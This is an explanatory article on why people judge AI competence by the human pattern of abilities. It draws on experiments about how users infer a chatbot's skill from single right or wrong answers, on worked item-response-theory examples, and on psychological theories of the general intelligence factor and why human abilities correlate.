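# Judging AI competence by the human pattern of abilities

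## What does it mean to judge an AI by the human pattern of abilities?

To judge an AI by the human pattern of abilities is to expect it to have the same combinations of skills that people have, and to find the same things easy or hard. Someone who reasons this way would conclude that a system that fails a question a child could answer can't be good for much, and that a system that does brilliant mathematics will be capable elsewhere too. By this reasoning, two events four days apart in November 2026 would lead to opposite conclusions.

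On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirmed the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

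*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), published on 24 November, contains 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The answer is four, but models from several companies got it wrong.

Both halves of this contrast need qualifying. Claude had an expert's guidance through months of repeated work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Google group went looking for failures, building its exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Even so, the best five of the 18 models it tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to about 86% only when a model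 had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Nobody has shown that the version of Claude behind the proof would miscount the mugs. Still, AI systems of the same period helped to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century and a half, and occasionally got questions wrong that an ordinary adult would find easy. Kelly and colleagues mention the Riemann proof in their introduction to make this point.

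### The human template

A *capability profile* is the pattern of a person's or system's strengths and weaknesses across many tasks, as distinct from their average level. Two students who both average 70% in mathematics and French have the same level, but their profiles are quite different if one scores 70 in each subject and the other scores 95 in mathematics and 45 in French.

*Human difficulty* is how hard a task is for people, and researchers usually measure it as the share of people who fail. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, did so for 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They recruited adults online and collected about 40 answers to each question. The share of wrong answers averaged 30% and ranged from 0% on the easiest question to 92% on the hardest. These figures measure difficulty only for people, so they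 don't show how well an AI would do on the same questions.

The *human template* is the assumption that an AI's abilities are bundled and ordered by difficulty as a person's are. "Bundled" means that skill in one field goes with skill in others, and "ordered" means that whoever can do the hard tasks in a field can do the easy ones. The assumption about ordering involves what Dreyfuss and Raux call *human projection*, which is treating human difficulty as a guide to what an AI will find difficult.

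Anyone who holds the template will draw two inferences from an AI's behaviour:

- An easy failure shows general weakness. If the system cannot count mugs, it cannot do anything harder.
- A hard success shows general strength. If the system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it can do most of what a first-rate mathematician can do, and probably a good deal outside mathematics.

The first inference tends to make an AI look weaker, and so safer, than it may be. The second tends to make it look stronger, which some people will find reassuring and others alarming. Dreyfuss and Raux found in experiments that people do reason about AI in roughly this way. The design of the Google exam partly reflects the same reasoning. Its makers kept a question only if a leading model's failure on it would look absurd beside the best work that people credit to the model. A miscounted mug looks absurd, rather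 than like an ordinary error, only to someone who already has some idea of which skills go together.

### Why both inferences work for people

Both of the template's inferences are good when applied to people, and the statistics of ordinary exams explain why.

Most modern standardised tests rest on item response theory, a family of models that estimate what a test-taker can do from a record of right and wrong answers. The simplest of these models gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a right answer then depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

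P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Every extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Now take two agents, a strong one with ability 2 and a weak one with ability −2, and two questions, an easy one with difficulty −3 and a hard one with difficulty 3. An observer sees one answer and has to guess which agent gave it. The formula yields these chances:

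| Result | Strong agent | Weak agent | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy question | 0.007 | 0.27 | Weak, by about 40 to 1 |
| Fails the hard question | 0.73 | 0.99 | Weak, by about 1.4 to 1 |
| Passes the easy question | 0.99 | 0.73 | Strong, by about 1.4 to 1 |
| Passes the hard question | 0.27 | 0.007 | Strong, by about 40 to 1 |

The first row shows a miss on the easy question. The strong agent is five points above that question and almost never misses it, while the weak agent is only one point above it and misses it about a quarter of the time. A miss here is therefore roughly 40 times as likely to have come from the weak agent. A miss on the hard question is much weaker evidence, since both agents usually miss it. A pass on the hard question is firm evidence of the strong agent, but a pass on the easy one means little because both agents usually pass it.

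The observer can use these ratios to predict how the agent will do on everything else in the field. Suppose the observer initially thinks the two agents equally likely and wants to predict whether this one will pass a middling question, with difficulty 0. Before any evidence, the chance of a pass is 50%. It drops to about 14% if the agent fails an easy question but only to about 44% if it fails a hard one, and it rises to about 86% if the agent passes a hard one.

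The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Dreyfuss and Raux work with a class of models in which a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is harder, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easier. The common formulas for scoring tests all meet that condition. The model assumes that one number captures an agent's ability, so agents rank the same on every task. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that this assumption may fail if different agents are good at different kinds of task.

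To extend the argument from one field to another, such as from mathematics to law, the observer also needs the bundling half of the template. Suppose an agent that is weak in one field has an 80% chance of being weak in the other, and an agent that is strong in one has an 80% chance of being strong in the other. After the agent fails an easy task in the first field, the observer should be about 98% sure that it is weak there and about 79% sure that it is weak in the second. If ability in the two fields were unrelated, the second figure would stay at 50%, however easy the failed task was. How much an observer can infer about a person's general ability from such a failure therefore depends on how closely human abilities are correlated.

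Most people easily drop the bundling assumption when they deal with simpler machines. A pocket calculator multiplies much faster than an accountant, but as Metz (2026) observes in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, that did not mean it could replace one. The assumption is harder to drop with chatbots. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this is because users have little idea how chatbots work, so they fall back on what they know about people, and because companies often design chatbots to seem human.

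### What happens when human difficulty is the wrong scale

The 40 to 1 ratio in the table assumes that the easy question is easy for whoever answers it. That is reasonable for a human test-taker, because the difficulty score comes from other humans, but for an AI it needs separate evidence. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave their 414 questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023, it got about 82% of them right, and human difficulty barely predicted which ones it missed. That model is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux did not offer the result as a description of later ones. The result does show that a system can outscore the average person on a test without the same questions being easy for both.

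The same formula can show how this affects the inference. Suppose that how hard a question is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for an AI. Half of the questions that people find easy have difficulty −3 for the AI and half have difficulty 3, and the same is true of the questions that people find hard. A strong AI will then fail a human-easy question 37% of the time, and a weak one 63% of the time. The failure still favours "weak", but only by about 1.7 to 1, and a failure on a human-hard question favours it by exactly as much. Someone who treats the failure on the easy question as 40 to 1 evidence therefore overstates it more than twentyfold. Someone who treats success on a human-hard question as equally strong evidence that the AI is strong makes the same error in the other direction.

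Projection need not be total to do damage. Dreyfuss and Raux describe it with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

Suppose a question has difficulty −3 for humans but 3 for the AI. An observer with λ = 1 treats a failure on it as 40 to 1 evidence of weakness, when the correct ratio is 1.4 to 1. An observer with λ = 0.5, who has corrected for half the difference, places the question at 0 and still gets about 7 to 1. An observer who knew exactly which questions were easy for the AI would be right to treat a failure on one of them as 40 to 1 evidence. The error therefore comes from the scale of difficulty people use, and their rule for weighing evidence doesn't need to change.

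When a single agent fails the easy question and passes the hard one, the two results cancel exactly in the original model. The strong agent produces this pair with probability 0.007 × 0.27 and the weak agent with probability 0.27 × 0.007, so an observer learns nothing about which of the two it is. But either agent would produce the pair only about once in 550 tries, while the AI for which human difficulty is noise would produce it about 23% of the time, or nearly 130 times as often. The sensible conclusion is that the human scale probably does not fit this agent, a possibility that arguing over whether it is strong or weak overlooks.

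This holds only if the observer picked the two questions without knowing the answers. By the same formula, a strong agent that faces a hundred easy questions has about an even chance of missing at least one. A screenshot of that miss, shared on social media, would look like 40 to 1 evidence but be much weaker.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The usual word for such a mixture is "jagged", and O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces its history. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in a paper on consultants working with AI, described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems and yet wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9.

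Specific examples of AI weaknesses quickly become outdated. Metz reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. He also gave a newer example, in which a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to get his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

People's abilities are uneven too. Many good novelists cannot do long division, and many good surgeons cannot draw. The template can even mislead people about each other. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a native speaker who hears a foreigner make "basic" grammar mistakes and wrongly concludes that the foreigner is poorly educated, when the mistakes are basic only for someone who grew up with the language.

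*Jaggedness* means that an AI's abilities are uneven compared with the human pattern. Metz quotes Karpathy as saying that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, both "by human standards". Which profile looks jagged depends on whose difficulty sets the order of the tasks. If someone lined up a thousand tasks from easiest to hardest for people, a typical person's success rate would fall fairly smoothly along the line, while an AI's might jump about. Reordering the same tasks by their difficulty for the AI would make its curve smooth and the human curve jagged.

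## Do people judge AI as they judge other people?

In experiments, people expect an AI to do better on tasks that are easier for humans, though they rely on human difficulty less than when they predict other people's performance. The evidence is stronger for what people expect of an AI than for how they then use it.

Much of the evidence comes from Dreyfuss and Raux, who used 414 mathematics problems. These suited the question well because how hard people found a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would miss it. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82%, compared with 67% for the average person.

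### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

In December 2023 Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT had done on these problems, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person had done. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus.

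Participants' predictions averaged 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for people, both close to the actual success rates, but they were inaccurate for individual problems. Each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem lowered the prediction for a person by about 6.6 points and the prediction for ChatGPT by about 3.2. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the problems that were easiest for people, which was too high, and about a 65% chance on the hardest, which was too low.

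Predictions for ChatGPT may have fallen only half as steeply with difficulty because participants treated it as a person who is good at mathematics, rather than because they only half believed it would find the same problems hard. They thought it was better at mathematics than a random person, and difficulty should matter less to a strong test-taker over this range of problems. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' predictions for other people fell by about 3.5 points for each 10-point rise in difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

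Dreyfuss and Raux stop short of calling this a bias, since a typical user may have no better starting point.

### Learning from one answer

In the second part of the experiment, participants predicted the result on one hard problem, saw a real answer to a different problem, and then revised their prediction. The answer was either right or wrong, and the problem it answered was either one of the easiest or one of the hardest in the set.

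Participants revised their predictions for ChatGPT as test theory says they should for a person, raising them more after a right answer to a hard problem and lowering them more after a wrong answer to an easy one. In this experiment, difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a right answer raised predictions about 13 points more if the problem was hard, while a wrong answer lowered them about 5 points more if it was easy. For human test-takers, the differences were about 16 and 11 points.

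Some of that may have little to do with ability. Participants always predicted performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem was also a success on a similar one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may reason directly from one task to a similar one, as well as through a general judgement of ability.

### Why one ability score leads to all-or-nothing choices

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that the error can persist even after people have used an AI for months and seen many results. In their model, a manager has two kinds of work, one easy for people and one hard, and can give each kind to people or to an AI. The manager knows how good people are at both, but assumes that the AI has a single level of ability and that each kind of work is as hard for the AI as it is for people. A choice is stable if its results give the manager no reason to change it. Using the AI for only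 one kind of work is never stable, even when it is the most profitable choice.

The test formula from the previous section shows why. Suppose that people get 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 66% of both. The best arrangement is to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people. If human ability is set at 0, the easy problems have a difficulty of −1.27 and the hard ones 1.21. The manager then looks for the AI ability that best fits the results:

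| The manager uses the AI for | Best-fitting ability | Implied success on easy problems | Implied success on hard problems | The manager's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 1.87 | 96% | 66% | Use it for both |
| Easy problems only | −0.60 | 66% | 14% | Stop using it |
| Both | 0.90 | 90% | 42% | Keep using it for both |

A manager who starts with the best arrangement, giving the AI only the hard problems, sees it succeed and concludes that it would be superb at easy ones. The manager then gives it the easy work too, which it does worse than people. But the single ability score that best fits all the results still puts the AI ahead of people on both kinds of work, so the manager never switches back. A manager who doesn't use the AI at all is also stuck, because they see no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

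This is an extreme case. A real manager would probably notice eventually that the AI was getting a third of the easy problems wrong. The manager in the model can't make sense of those errors, because he can't consider the possibility that the AI finds different problems hard from the ones people do.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested a milder prediction, that people would make fewer all-or-nothing choices if the AI seemed less human. Participants assigned each of 60 problems, half easy and half hard, to a person or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. The success rates were those in the table. At the end they chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal terms.

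At the end, 34% of those who worked with Morgan gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who had the black box. With Morgan, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% with the black box. Human-like presentation therefore seems to encourage the error, but most participants avoided it even with Morgan. The error also made little difference to the expected score, since the best split of the 20 final problems would yield about 14.4 right answers on average and giving them all to the AI would yield about 13.2.

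This result needs some caution too. The 309 people in an earlier, larger sample also gave the black box both kinds of work less often, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many of them had misjudged which problems were hard for people, and then ran the smaller sample with the problems labelled as grade-school or high-school level.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

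People also seem to judge an AI's mistakes by how understandable they would be if a person made them. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

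In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. One group saw useless answers that other parents had rated as fairly understandable misreadings, and the other group saw answers that were just as useless but stranger. The stranger answers cut participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more.

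Afterwards, participants chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is the better evidence.

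### From one subject to another

All of these experiments stay within one field. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how far people generalise across fields. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

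For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change how people expected it to do on the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find the pairs that would change people's minds, and collected more judgements on those. By its predictions, a wrong answer in chemistry makes people doubt the AI on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what they expect in arithmetic. A wrong answer to a simple question about colour is also more likely than a right one to change what they expect on a complex chemistry question. People seem to generalise about as far from an AI's answers as they would from a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly take the findings as a sign that people think ability in mathematics is more closely linked to ability in physics than to ability in literature.

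After longer experience with an AI on one task, people may carry their judgement of it over to very different tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task they revised their estimates only about half as much as probability theory prescribes, so an inaccurate starting estimate would be slow to correct. Some carry-over is sensible if a system that is good at one task is more likely to be good at another, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in expecting rational users to start afresh with each task.

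### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues also show how these generalisations can make a more capable model less reliable in use. For example, two models might both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, A would score 100 out of 300 and B would score 200.

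Suppose people now choose which questions to ask. After a few tries they correctly see that A can only do arithmetic, so they give it only those 100 questions and get 100 right answers. They see B solve arithmetic and advanced calculus problems, assume that it can do everything in between, and give it all 300. B's error rate in use is 33% and A's is zero, even though B is at least as good as A on every question.

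B still produces twice as many right answers, so whether it is the worse choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Vafa and colleagues found the same when they compared eight real models, using their small language model to estimate what people would expect of each. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on any answer with a better than even chance of being right, but worst for a user who demanded 99% confidence. The reversal was slight, though, because all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

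The 2023 study that coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" gives a better idea of the possible harm. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it. The study appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

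About half of the consultants did 18 new-product development tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The rest analysed a business case in which the spreadsheets were misleading unless the consultant also read the interview notes closely. On that task, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

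Trained professionals can evidently rely on an AI where they shouldn't. The experiment does not show that they did so because they judged it as they would a person, since persuasive writing or haste could have had the same effect.

### A null result from 2026

If people punish an AI tool more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones, they should pay less for a tool that fails at easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

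Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, which gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction.

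The study was large enough to make a difference of five cents unlikely, but not a difference of two or three cents, which is about the effect of two extra errors by the tool. Participants also answered a questionnaire about the usefulness of AI before and after, and their answers shifted somewhat in the predicted direction. The p-value was 0.036 on a one-sided test, but would be about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test.

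This result conflicts less with Dreyfuss and Raux's than it appears to. Their participants saw a single answer. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten, and those who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. In the simple test formula, an estimate of ability from a fixed set of tasks depends only on how many the test-taker gets right, not on which ones, because the hard successes make up for the easy failures. Someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool and reasoned by that formula would rate it the same in both conditions.

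Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people don't mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. The ten diagrams ran in rough order of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot. A user who knows that a tool fails on simple diagrams can plan around those failures. They propose testing this explanation with errors that are harder to predict. They also suggest that bids may not reflect every change in belief. Averaging the bids could also hide a change if participants who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid less for those and more for complex ones.

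Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. More frequent readers and viewers showed no such difference. One would expect this if people were learning that AI fails in unexpected places, but the result comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups.

### Do the findings hold for newer systems?

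Nobody appears to have repeated Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments with a model from 2025 or 2026. ChatGPT 3.5 only supplied the answers for people to judge, so its age matters less than it would in a study of what AI can do. It matters more that the judgements are old, because people have since had several more years to get used to chatbots.

The tasks that are hard for language models still differ from those that are hard for people, so judging AI by human difficulty leads to mistakes. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that language models scored 100% on an addition task that economists use in experiments because people find it demanding, but struggled to count zeros, which people find easier.

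Other wrong expectations about AI have little to do with how difficult a task is. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save them more than a minute per task, which was more than it actually saved. They overestimated the saving on both easier and harder tasks, which looks more like general optimism about AI than projection of human abilities onto it.

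## Why do abilities go together in people?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some of the earliest careful evidence came from the English psychologist Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which compared boys at a preparatory school on classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two musical tones apart. Spearman measured each relationship with a correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

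All 15 correlations between the six measures were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between music and telling tones apart. The boys' musical talent was more closely related to their mathematics (0.51).

Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across test-takers, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Spearman's main result came from only 22 pupils, but later researchers have found the same pattern with many kinds of test and in many populations. The pattern is only a tendency, however. Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from outstanding intellectually.

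### How to extract a general factor

Spearman proposed that every measure depends partly on something common to them all and partly on something specific to itself. The *general factor*, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that summarises most of a positive manifold. A measure's "loading" is its correlation with *g*. If two measures share only *g*, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

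Four of Spearman's measures are enough to show how this works:

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

Multiplying the correlation of classics with English by that of classics with mathematics, and then dividing by that of English with mathematics, cancels out everything except the loading of classics, squared:

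(0.78 × 0.70) / 0.64 = 0.85

The loading of classics is the square root of this, 0.92. Dividing the correlations between classics and the other subjects by 0.92 gives loadings of 0.84 for English, 0.76 for mathematics and 0.68 for music.

This calculation did not use the correlations of music with English and mathematics, so they provide a test of it. The loadings predict 0.58 for music with English and 0.52 for music with mathematics, and Spearman observed 0.51 for both. A single factor therefore fits these four measures fairly well. Squaring each loading gives the share of the differences between pupils on that measure that the factor accounts for, and these shares average about 65%. Modern software does much the same for dozens of tests, looking for the loadings that best fit all the correlations together.

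Spearman drew a stronger conclusion than his data supported. He corrected his correlations for measurement error and found that the common element in the boys' schoolwork correlated at 1.04 with the common element in their music and pitch discrimination. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the correction was clearly imprecise. He averaged this figure with a second estimate of 0.96 and concluded that the two elements were identical.

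### How much the general factor can predict

Later researchers found that one factor could not explain all the correlations between abilities. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mentally rotating shapes. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* describes how the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data in 1993 and arranged human abilities in three levels. The general factor is at the top, above eight broad abilities that include reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, memory and visual perception. Each broad ability covers between 4 and 14 narrow ones, such as finding the rule behind a series. Carroll relied partly on his own judgement to decide which narrow abilities belonged together.

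The general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people on intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). If it accounts for half the differences on each of two tests, and the tests share nothing else, their scores will correlate at 0.5. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on one test then has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half on the other.

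That is better than a coin toss but below the 80% in the earlier example of two fields, which would require a correlation of about 0.8. Some school subjects do correlate that strongly. Kyllonen reports correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between mathematics, science, verbal skills and problem solving in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. But for two typical mental tests, failing an easy question on one should make an observer only about 66% sure of weakness on the other, compared with 79% in the earlier example.

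Exceptional talent generalises even less. If a mathematics test and another test have a correlation of 0.5, a person who is one in 740 at mathematics should on average be about one in 15 on the other test. Even that may be an overestimate, because tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out in *What Is IQ?*. They also report that people's worst performances predict their general factor better than their best ones do.

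### What could cause the correlations

A general factor appears whenever all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, so finding one does not show why the tests correlate. Psychologists have proposed several causes, which have different implications for a mind that was not born, schooled or embodied as people are.

The most common view is that *g* reflects a single capacity that people have in different amounts and use in all mental work. Spearman later called it mental energy. Other candidates include the speed of information processing, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and brain size. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that such factors matter, but note that researchers have not agreed on any of them as the single cause. If there is one capacity and a machine could have it too, the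 machine's success in one field would be good evidence of its ability in others. But the human correlations give no reason to expect this of a machine if the capacity is a property of nerve cells.

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general capacity. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that every test uses a sample of them. If there are 100 bonds and each test uses a random 50, two tests will share about 25 bonds, half of those each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

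Van der Maas and colleagues summarise some well-known difficulties with Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although one would expect them to use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks but correlate only modestly. Brain damage can impair one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts a more general loss. Conway and colleagues add that Thomson never said what the bonds were. Still, his example shows that the correlations depend on which processes two tasks share. If a machine translates and does arithmetic by different processes from ours, the two tasks may share more processes in the machine than they do in people, or none.

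#### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop, an idea they call mutualism. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plant, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality. The effects of the lake's parts on one another could explain these correlations without a single underlying cause.

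In their model every ability grows until it reaches a level set by its own limit and by the help it gets:

final level = own limit + M × (sum of the final levels of all other abilities)

M is the strength of the help. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew all the limits independently. With M at 0, the abilities did not correlate. With M at 0.05, they correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well. Solving the equations shows why:

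final level = (own limit + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so a person with a high sum tends to do well at everything. But one person's sum may be high because of memory and another's because of language.

The simulation also shows why correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right. In another version, the abilities did not help each other, but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if all the abilities depended on one capacity. The resulting correlations between abilities were nearly the same as when the abilities helped each other.

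If mutualism is right, the human pattern comes largely from how people grow up. Children develop language, memory and reasoning together over many years, and each supports the others. We would have no reason to expect the same pattern in a machine that acquired its skills separately. A machine whose skills improved each other during training might show a similar pattern, though its most strongly linked skills could differ from those in people.

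#### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway proposed another explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. They argue that most tests require a skill specific to the material, such as verbal or spatial skill, and several executive processes, which keep a person focused on the goal and block out distractions. So many tests require executive processes that a weakness in these processes lowers scores on almost every test, even though no single process is required for all of them.

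In this theory, unlike Thomson's, strength in one domain cannot make up for failure in another, so the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting each of its demands. Suppose a puzzle makes both spatial and executive demands. Someone with an 88% chance of meeting the spatial demand and a 12% chance of meeting the executive one will solve it about 10% of the time. Raising the spatial chance to 98% increases this only to about 12%.

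Such a bottleneck would explain why correlations are stronger among people of lower ability. Their executive processes often hold them back whatever the material, while people with good executive processes differ mainly in their specific skills. The theory also correctly predicted that correlations between working memory tasks would weaken more at high ability than correlations between simpler memory tasks. Its main gap, as Conway and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not specify exactly what the executive processes are.

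Kovacs and Conway conclude that *g* is an index, like socioeconomic status. Income is part of what socioeconomic status summarises, so a person's high status does not cause their high income. A machine might not have the human bottleneck, in which case its failures would not spread across subjects as a distracted person's do. It might also have a different bottleneck, which would link its failures on tasks that people consider unrelated.

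Only the single-capacity view gives a direct reason to expect abilities to go together in a machine as they do in people, and only if machines can have that capacity. Positive correlations between AI models' scores would not be enough to show that machines have it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that such correlations could come from either shared training data or a shared mechanism.

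### Are there several intelligences?

In 1983, the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed that people have several relatively independent intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial, bodily and social ones, rather than one general intelligence. He based this partly on patients with brain injuries and people with isolated talents.

Psychologists who study test scores usually reply that the abilities they can measure are not independent. Even in Spearman's small sample, music correlated with every school subject. Carroll's hierarchy also includes distinct abilities below the general factor. Kyllonen reports a further criticism, that separate scores for the broad abilities often add little reliable information because the general factor matters so much.

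This reply is strong for the abilities that standard tests cover, but weaker for social and bodily skills, which those tests mostly leave out. Kyllonen himself proposes adding emotional intelligence and collaboration to the usual list. Abilities can also be separate even if they correlate. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but a person can lose an arm and keep both legs. So Gardner may be right that different mechanisms produce different abilities, even though he was wrong to play down how strongly those abilities correlate across people.

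### The skills that almost everyone has

The positive manifold concerns differences between people, so it leaves out what they have in common. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, trace this separation to a division Lee Cronbach described in 1957, between psychologists who study the general mechanisms of thought and those who study how individuals differ.

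Almost every healthy adult can recognise a friend, cross a room without falling over, follow a conversation and count a few mugs. Intelligence tests for adults don't measure these skills because nearly everyone would get full marks. A task that everyone passes can't correlate with anything, since its scores don't vary. A basic skill may therefore be essential to every item on a test and still not show up in the correlations. Spearman suggested a milder version of this effect among university students, whose correlations he thought were lower partly because they were a select group.

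Designers of human tests therefore take for granted that test-takers share basic features of human intelligence, as the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes. This assumption can fail even for people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who would have struggled with a conventional intelligence test just because he had lost the ability to speak.

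These shared skills, more than the correlations, explain why people are so confident that an expert can do simple things. Nobody doubts that a surgeon can recognise her own car, but that confidence has little to do with her being a surgeon. If 999 in 1,000 adults can do something, learning that someone is a surgeon can raise the chance that she can do it by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

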